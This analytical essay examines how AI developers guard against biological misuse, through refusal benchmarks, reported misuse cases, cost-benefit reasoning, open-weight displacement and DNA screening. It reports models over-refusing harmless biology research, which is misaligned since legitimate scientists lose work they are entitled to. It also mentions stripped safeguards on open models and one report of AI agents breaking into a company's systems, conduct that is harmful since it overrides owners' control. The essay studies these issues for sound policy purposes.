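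The average also doesn't show which users the false alarms affect. Suppose that 8,499 of the 9,999 false alarms come from patients, students and doctors, and the other 1,500 from toxicologists and virologists. A developer could then achieve the whole 85% cut by eliminating false alarms for the first group, with no improvement for the second. Anthropic described something close to this in August, except that it blocks professional research deliberately.

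Five harmful queries get through in this example, both before and after the cut. In practice, narrowing a classifier may let more through, so a fall in false alarms is an improvement only if the classifier still catches the harmful queries. Developers can't measure misses by counting alarms, so they have to test the classifier on questions for which experts have already decided the proper treatment.

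### BioTIER: short questions in three tiers

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes how SecureBio built its refusal test along these lines. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts by hand, and every prompt went through three rounds of expert review.

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts, to be refused for almost everyone) covers topics such as acquiring live high-risk pathogens.
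- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern (149 prompts, to be answered only for verified scientists) includes subjects such as general methods for engineering viruses.
- Related Biology (144 prompts, to be answered for everyone) covers harmless biology, although ten of its 24 themes are deliberately close to the boundary with dangerous work.

SecureBio gave each prompt to 52 models ten times, without tools and without trying to bypass their safeguards. If the developer's filter didn't block the prompt, three smaller AI models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A reply that did so with warnings still counted as an answer, while one that offered only general information counted as a refusal. The three judges agreed about 96% of the time.

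The table gives results for some of the models. The middle columns show how many of the 398 prompts in the two riskier tiers each model refused. SecureBio retested four of the models on 2 July.

| Model | Risky prompts refused, first run | Risky prompts refused, 2 July | Harmless prompts answered, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | – | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | – | 78.7% |
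| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | – | 98–100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | – | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| Mistral's three models | 9–10% | – | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | – | 98–100% |

The strictest models also refused harmless questions most often, but the size of this tradeoff varied a good deal. Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 1.5 percentage points fewer of the risky prompts than Sonnet 4.6, yet it answered at least ten points more of the harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 points more of the risky prompts in July than in May, while the share of harmless questions it answered hardly changed. A developer can apparently improve a model's handling of one kind of prompt without making it much worse on the other.

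Most of the harmless questions that the strict models refused were close to the boundary. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. This could affect a student who wants to understand why a pathogen is dangerous, not to grow it.

A model that scores 95% on average can also have a serious gap on one dangerous subject. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of the risky prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme.

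BioTIER measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or useful, so a confident mistake counts the same as expert guidance. It uses single questions in English and doesn't test persistent attempts to break the safeguards. The combined score for risky prompts counts every answer to a prompt in the dual-use tier as a failure, which is right for a public chatbot but would unfairly penalise a model for verified scientists. Some AI companies helped to pay for the test's development, though Marshall and colleagues say funders had no part in its design or analysis.

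### BioSecBench-Refusal: research tasks with and without a hidden hazard

Professional researchers increasingly give models whole tasks, with data files and software, which BioTIER's short questions don't represent. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested refusals on this kind of work. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. One routine task is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. The fictional requests look like normal laboratory work, and an agent would have to analyse the attached data to discover the danger.

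Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model open files and use tools, and ran each combination three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with a hidden hazard. Claude Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than those with a hidden hazard.

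Filters outside the model caused most of the refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond mostly to words such as "pathogen" and too little to the biology.

They are probably right, although the design of the test contributes to the result. The specialists based the routine tasks on research with alarming vocabulary and kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous ones. This is a fair test of whether a filter responds to more than wording, but it doesn't estimate how often a filter would interrupt ordinary laboratory work.

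The paper's other evidence for this explanation is weaker. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the wording triggers both kinds of refusal, but the same correlation would appear if some developers were stricter about all biology.

In another version of the test, the agent judged whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%, a small gain based on the few tasks that the filters let through. In one harness, however, GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks. More reasoning seems to have made it more likely to refuse harmless work as well as dangerous work.

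The benchmark in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* comes from American Wetware and LatchBio, two companies with an interest in AI that biologists can use. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of its authors, writes there of his own work with frontier AI that "my daily experience is one of frustration". The authors accept that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that a developer might reasonably refuse some of them.

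*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), also written by people who work at a company, controls more tightly for wording. It uses 47 sets of three protein-design prompts, and the prompts in each set give the same task with different target proteins. In one set, the first prompt is to design a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein that some cancer drugs target. In the other two, the targets are a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin that US regulations control. The EGFR prompt is very similar to our researcher's antibody question.

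The 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of these prompts. A high refusal rate doesn't show good judgement, since a model could reach 100% by refusing everything. Weidener and colleagues therefore also use Youden's J, a measure of how well a test separates two groups. Here it is roughly the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of the risky prompts and 80% of the harmless ones gets 0.10, while a less strict model that refuses 70% and 5% gets 0.65. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but was only seventh by total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts, so the difference must have come mainly from refusing more harmless ones.

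The two benchmarks also count mistakes differently. RefusalBench classifies prompts by their target, so a prompt about a protein that binds to a toxin goes in its riskiest tier. BioSecBench-Refusal treats a very similar request as routine antivenom research. A model that refused both would gain credit on RefusalBench and lose it on BioSecBench-Refusal. The toxins differ in how strictly governments control them, which may justify some of the difference. Still, readers can learn little from a safeguard's error rate unless they know who decided which requests it should have answered.

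### Safeguards change after release

None of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from an external filter when SecureBio tested it in May, but almost all of them did in July. Google probably added or tightened a filter between the tests.

SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly, and in November it reported an even faster change. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while refusing about 99% of the risky prompts throughout. SecureBio also found that Grok 4.7's refusal rate for risky prompts had fallen from 88.5% to about 80% since early October. Both changes came from filters outside the models.

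The result for Opus 5.5 is also useful evidence about Fable, because Anthropic said it had given Opus 5.5 safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's. If the safeguards were nearly identical, Fable 5.1 would also have refused more than 60% of BioTIER's harmless prompts in late October, well after the 85% reduction. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because many of BioTIER's harmless prompts lie near the boundary, whereas people using Anthropic's products mostly ask about other things. But it suggests that the safety margin was still wide for anyone whose interests were close to virology or biosecurity.

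The improvement in early November also fits Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 blocks fewer biology requests. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 62.7% to 43.3%, a drop of about 31%, while Anthropic reported a 40% drop for its products. The two figures needn't match, because the models and questions differ. A laboratory that tried one of these models in October and gave up might well get a different result a month later.

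### Projects that arrive in pieces

BioTIER assesses single questions and BioSecBench-Refusal assesses single tasks, but a real project consists of many of both. Wintermute and colleagues think a harmful use of AI is unlikely to come from one prompt and, like a beneficial project, would require many exchanges, with laboratory results in between.

Biological research queries are hard to sort because most steps in the research, such as purifying a protein, are common to legitimate and harmful projects. Questions that are equally likely in both don't help distinguish them, however many a user asks, unless the combination is unusual.

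Several questions that are each slightly more typical of harmful projects are stronger evidence together than any one of them alone. Suppose one project in 100,000 is harmful, and a certain kind of question is twice as likely to come up in a harmful project as in a harmless one. After one such question, the chance that the project is harmful is still only about two in 100,000. After ten, if each is independent evidence, it is about one in 100. That would justify a closer look by a person, but a classifier that judged each question separately would have rated every one as low risk. Even so, about 99 of every 100 projects that the developer examined would be harmless.

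Anthropic keeps records for 30 days, which makes this kind of analysis possible. But research often takes longer, so records of a project's early steps may be gone by the time the later ones look suspicious, unless the company already had a reason to keep them. The company also can't see what happens in the laboratory or in a customer's other software. One advantage of trusted access is that the company knows the customer's approved purpose, which helps it interpret the records it has.

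False alarms also disrupt legitimate researchers more on long projects. An agent that designs a protein may send the model dozens of requests, and a refusal at any of them can stop the work. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of requests, independently of one another, an agent that makes 50 requests has about a 61% chance of finishing without an interruption. If flagged requests fall back to a weaker model, that model may be able to continue the work, but the researcher then has to check which parts of the design it produced.

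## Whether safeguards should cover biological research queries

A laboratory loses time and money when it has to check the parts of a protein design that a weaker model produced. Whether developers should impose that burden depends on how much harm it prevents and whether another control could prevent the same harm with a smaller burden. Safeguards can cover biological research queries without blocking them, for example through fallback to a weaker model, trusted access or later monitoring. The dispute is mostly about professional research, such as our researcher's question about her antibody.

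### Five reported cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) details the five cases that Bettelheim and Owens reported, in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. The people involved were working scientists, and the company does not claim that they intended harm.

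| Research | Why Anthropic was concerned | What its biological classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | The work was to take place at a military research institute | Blocked the requests that led to the investigation |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Pandemic potential, and a user who hid behind an anonymous account | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
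| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A state-associated laboratory that planned to use live virus | Let it through; Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
| Collecting and optimising venom molecules, with painkillers as one aim | Some were related to toxins under export control | Largely let it through |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer, mostly for stated medical purposes | The researcher had Claude keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports | Largely let it through |

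The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. Anthropic is judging its own safeguard, but the estimate is plausible because neither model can do expert-level biology.

Banning accounts worked less well. The chikungunya scientists were customers of a platform that resold access to AI models, and its operator returned within days of the ban. Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research.

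Anthropic's safeguards did little to stop the venom and toxin projects because the company had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and the people running these projects were trained scientists working on new compounds. Anthropic banned their accounts for using Claude in countries where it doesn't offer the service. If they had worked in a country that Anthropic serves, its biological safeguards might not have stopped them.

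The cases are weaker evidence of harmful purpose than they first appear. A scientist in an unsupported country has to disguise her location to use Claude even for harmless work, so the disguise reveals little about her aims. The vague progress reports are more suspicious, but people also keep unpublished research secret for ordinary reasons. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

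CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* misapplies a remark Anthropic made about evaluations to the five cases. Anthropic said that evaluations provide evidence of capability but can't demonstrate that anyone would use that capability for a weapon. The cases are instead examples of real use, but they leave open what the scientists intended and, in most of them, how much Claude's help mattered.

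### The case for coverage

Anthropic argues for covering research queries partly because a capable attacker will ask them. In its view, people who are openly malicious are usually not very sophisticated. It gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A researcher in such a programme could describe her intentions honestly and still be contributing to a weapon, so a safeguard that stopped only openly hostile requests would miss her.

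But if the wording of a question doesn't reveal its purpose, a classifier that stops attackers will also stop honest scientists. Anthropic accepts this and concludes from the venom and toxin cases that a classifier can't both enable the benefits and prevent the harm. It also concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Anthropic runs such programmes, so it benefits from this conclusion, although it also loses customers by tightly restricting its general models.

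The severity of the possible harm is another reason for coverage. A developer can relax a safeguard that turns out to be too strict, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Strict safeguards can also do irreversible harm if they delay a drug and patients die waiting for it. The difference is still a reason to start with strict safeguards and loosen them later, especially while the abilities of new models are uncertain.

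The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) adds that the danger is growing quickly. The Commission, based at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they used a frontier model. It says this change took only months, over successive generations of models. The Commission is probably referring to Anthropic's own small trial, and writing a better plan is still some way from acquiring a weapon.

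### Objections and replies

Scientists who use these models, such as Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, complain first about lost research. Some of the restricted abilities are valuable for medicine. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. When Anthropic announced the result in August, it acknowledged that such abilities would speed up the development of therapies, but it kept them out of general access in its most capable model. Our antibody researcher wants help with very similar work.

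Steph Guerra of RAND replies that governments can fund ambitious projects to produce the biological data that medicine needs while reserving the data most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. She also wants managed access to AI models instead of blanket prohibitions. This would answer most of the objection if verification were quick and reliable, but an approval process that took months would still delay legitimate research.

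Safeguards that block research can also weaken defences against an attack. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which warns about AI, also wants the United States to invest in AI for detecting outbreaks, diagnosing disease, developing countermeasures and tracing the source of an attack. People who do this work have to ask about dangerous pathogens. OpenAI's Biodefense programme partly addresses this by giving vetted defenders a permissive model, but it can't help a hospital scientist who has no reason to apply until an outbreak begins.

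Peppin and colleagues reviewed the early evidence in 2024 and doubted that language models added much to what people could already find. If they are right, blocking a question achieves little. But later uplift trials found a clear benefit for plans and computer work, though not in the laboratory. The objection to blocking questions is therefore stronger for textbook facts than for help in applying them, and weakest for new designs, which are unpublished and so can't be found by searching.

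The rules for vetting users may also favour large firms. A big drug company has staff who can document its controls on insiders and name a person responsible for them, while a start-up with three employees may have an equally good reason to use the model but nobody to do the paperwork. Scientists outside the US face a harder limit, because OpenAI's academic plan is for US universities and Anthropic doesn't serve some countries.

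In an interview published by RAND, Guerra points to human genome data as a precedent, since its custodians already restrict access to protect privacy and security without preventing legitimate research. The comparison is encouraging, but a committee that releases genome data knows which data set the scientist will receive, while a model can answer questions that the developer didn't foresee when it approved the user. OpenAI also sponsors academic, non-profit and small teams, but only for biodefence. None of these replies helps an honest scientist in a country the developer doesn't serve. Anthropic's finding that most of the 35 research efforts were ordinary science suggests that there are many such scientists.

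### A break-even calculation

Suppose a safeguard costs C a year in lost research, and the catastrophe it might prevent would cost H. If the safeguard lowers the yearly probability of that catastrophe by Δp, it saves Δp × H a year on average. It is worthwhile if

Δp × H > C, or equivalently Δp > C/H.

If C is $1 billion and H is $10 trillion, the safeguard has to lower the yearly probability by more than 1 in 10,000. The table shows how much this figure changes under other assumptions.

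| Yearly research loss (C) | H = $1 trillion | H = $10 trillion | H = $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

How hard it is to achieve a reduction of 1 in 10,000 depends on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with. If the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard needs to remove just over a tenth of the risk. If it is 1 in 20,000, even a perfect safeguard would fall short. People who agree about how well classifiers work may therefore disagree about coverage only because they estimate the original danger differently.

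The inequality also applies to each extension of a safeguard. Suppose a narrow classifier that blocks questions about known weapons costs $100 million a year in lost research and lowers the probability by 1 in 10,000, so it easily passes. The developer then extends it to all professional biology, which costs another $900 million a year and lowers the probability by a further 1 in 50,000. The two together still pass, because they cost $1 billion and lower the probability by 1.2 in 10,000. But the extension alone would have to lower it by about 1 in 11,000 to pass, far more than it does. A developer that evaluated only the whole package would keep an extension that did more harm than good.

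Trusted access reduces C. If vetted scientists recover 80% of the lost research, C falls from $1 billion to $200 million, and the required reduction falls to 1 in 50,000. But access also reduces Δp if some vetted users are dangerous, so the net effect depends on how well users are vetted.

Nobody can yet measure Δp. We can't calculate a frequency without a record of AI-assisted pandemics, and Guerra says that it is very hard to test the risk of an attack from end to end. H is also uncertain. Past pandemics suggest a range, but an engineered pathogen could be worse than any of them, or fail to spread. C is probably the easiest to estimate. A developer could give some laboratories fuller access than others and compare what they accomplish, although the value of a drug that arrives late might not be clear for a decade.

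The formula leaves out the effect of lost biodefence research on H. Slower work on vaccines would increase H, so the lost research belongs on both sides. The formula also relies on averages, which treat a certain loss of $1 billion as equal to a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion. Many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe. That preference would justify a stricter safeguard than the table implies, though choosing one would still require some estimate of Δp.

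### Displacement to less guarded models

A safeguard prevents less harm if the people it stops can use another model. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models in 2026, and she told RAND that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap, so many actors could obtain a capable model that doesn't refuse requests. She added, as Peppin and colleagues do, that getting information is only one step towards an attack.

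The value of safeguards on closed models depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind them. SecureBio estimates the lag at about four months, and concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. On that estimate, safeguards would delay access to each new dangerous skill by about four months, after which people may be able to download an open-weight model with the same skill. That might be long enough to warn DNA suppliers or improve their screening, but most other defences take longer to build.

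Attackers switching to another model can greatly change the break-even calculation. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe in which the attacker relies on a particular model, and a safeguard on that model stops half of these attackers. If half of the stopped attackers then succeed with a different model, the safeguard lowers the yearly probability by 1 in 4,000, which is well above what is needed to justify it in the $1 billion example. If nine in ten succeed with a different model, the reduction is only 1 in 20,000, and the safeguard is no longer worthwhile.

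However, honest researchers can switch too. A chemist who can't get an answer from Fable 5 may get a good one from another company's model, or from an open-weight model that her employer runs on its own computers. Switching therefore reduces the harm a safeguard does as well as its benefit. If everyone could switch instantly to an equally good model, the safeguard would prevent nothing and do society almost no harm. A safeguard's value therefore depends on whether attackers switch more readily than researchers do.

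Anthropic's cases offer a little mixed evidence on whether safeguards lead users to switch to other developers' models. The platform that served the chikungunya scientists used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. The bird flu researcher kept using Anthropic's weakest models for weeks, although stronger open-weight models were presumably available. Habit and convenience may keep some users from switching, but a developer can't rely on that with a well-organised group.

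Supporters of open models argue that openness helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used one of them to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, whom the article quotes in reply, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and he doesn't think the industry should release dangerous capabilities openly. Delangue's argument is stronger for software than for biology. A company can install a security fix on thousands of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution.

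Developers of open-weight models have to take most precautions before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed testing practices for the distinct risks of these models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four of the practices they checked, and most followed none. Better tests would at least show beforehand whether a release would undo the protection that safeguards on closed models provide.

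Developers could also build safeguards that resist tampering, but Guerra is unsure whether these will ever work well. She points out that people can get around the protections on closed models too. She sees this as a reason to add other defences rather than abandon safeguards on queries.

### Controls outside the model

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy of that kind, with nine measures for preventing a large biological attack that uses AI. The measures have four aims:

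- managing access to dangerous information, through model safeguards and managed access
- keeping the necessary materials, such as synthetic DNA, from people who would misuse them
- detecting misuse early
- responding to an attack and identifying who was responsible quickly enough to deter people from trying

The strategy extends managed access to biological tools and data sets. According to Axios, Guerra is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about those from drug companies, which already restrict access because the material is proprietary. Managed access to these tools would shift some of the burden of safeguarding from chatbots to specialised models, which Epoch AI found seldom have safeguards.

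Screening by DNA suppliers is the most developed control on materials. A supplier compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying sequence, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. In the United States, screening was voluntary for a long time. Gammack, writing from the point of view of a DNA company in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. AI developers have the same displacement problem. Gammack wants binding rules, which would protect the public and also protect his company from cheaper rivals.

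On 5 November 2026, the US government made part of the system compulsory. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes a new national policy that requires researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from officially approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders. The government will phase the rules in over 340 days.

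Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague and worried that its technical limits left room for evasion. The policy applies only to new benchtop machines. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or replace those already in laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to implement much of the policy quickly, and Endy isn't sure it will get the money.

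The largest gap is that the new U.S. purchasing rule for DNA covers only federal grantees. It leaves out a person working alone with private money, who is close to the novice in most companies' threat models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, thinks the government has designed a workable system for federally funded science and wants Congress to extend it (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Esvelt hopes the policy will push suppliers to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for skilled people working alone to get dangerous sequences.

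AI companies have also encouraged Congress. In June, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories called it one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures. They may well be right, but the measure is also easy for them to support because, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes, the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers and not on AI developers.

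ChinaTalk also estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so American customers could send orders abroad if foreign rules were looser. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about American influence, arguing that foreign suppliers may adopt US screening standards to keep their access to the US market, even without a treaty. That seems most likely for large suppliers with many American customers.

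AI could make the screening harder. Most systems look for sequences that resemble known threats, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles a known threat but keeps its dangerous function. CSIS likewise says in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that fixed lists will not be enough once new organisms become fairly easy to design, though it judged this well beyond the AI systems of the time. The official US standard was due to change on 13 October to cover sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that, as of 2 October, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised to help suppliers apply the new standard.

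DNA screening and safeguards on queries stop partly different groups of people. Screening can stop someone who got all the advice he needed from an open-weight model, whereas no safeguard on Claude or GPT-6 could. Screening would do little to stop the orthopoxvirus laboratory in Anthropic's account, which planned to work with live virus. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins supports screening but calls it one measure among many, because there are other ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would reduce the damage from natural outbreaks too.

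For these reasons, screening can't fully replace safeguards on queries, but good screening would make those safeguards less valuable. If the yearly probability of an attack is again 1 in 1,000, a safeguard on queries that stops half of all attacks lowers it by 1 in 2,000. If DNA screening already stops 80% of attacks, the probability is 1 in 5,000 before the safeguard is added, and the safeguard lowers it by only 1 in 10,000. With C at $1 billion and H at $10 trillion, the safeguard then just breaks even, though it would be clearly worthwhile without screening. This example assumes that the two controls fail independently, which is probably wrong because a skilled attacker is more likely to get past both.

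States are harder for either control to stop. A sophisticated state with a weapons programme could presumably make its own DNA, and Guerra doubts that model safeguards alone would slow it down. She thinks early detection and a credible threat of identifying the attacker might.
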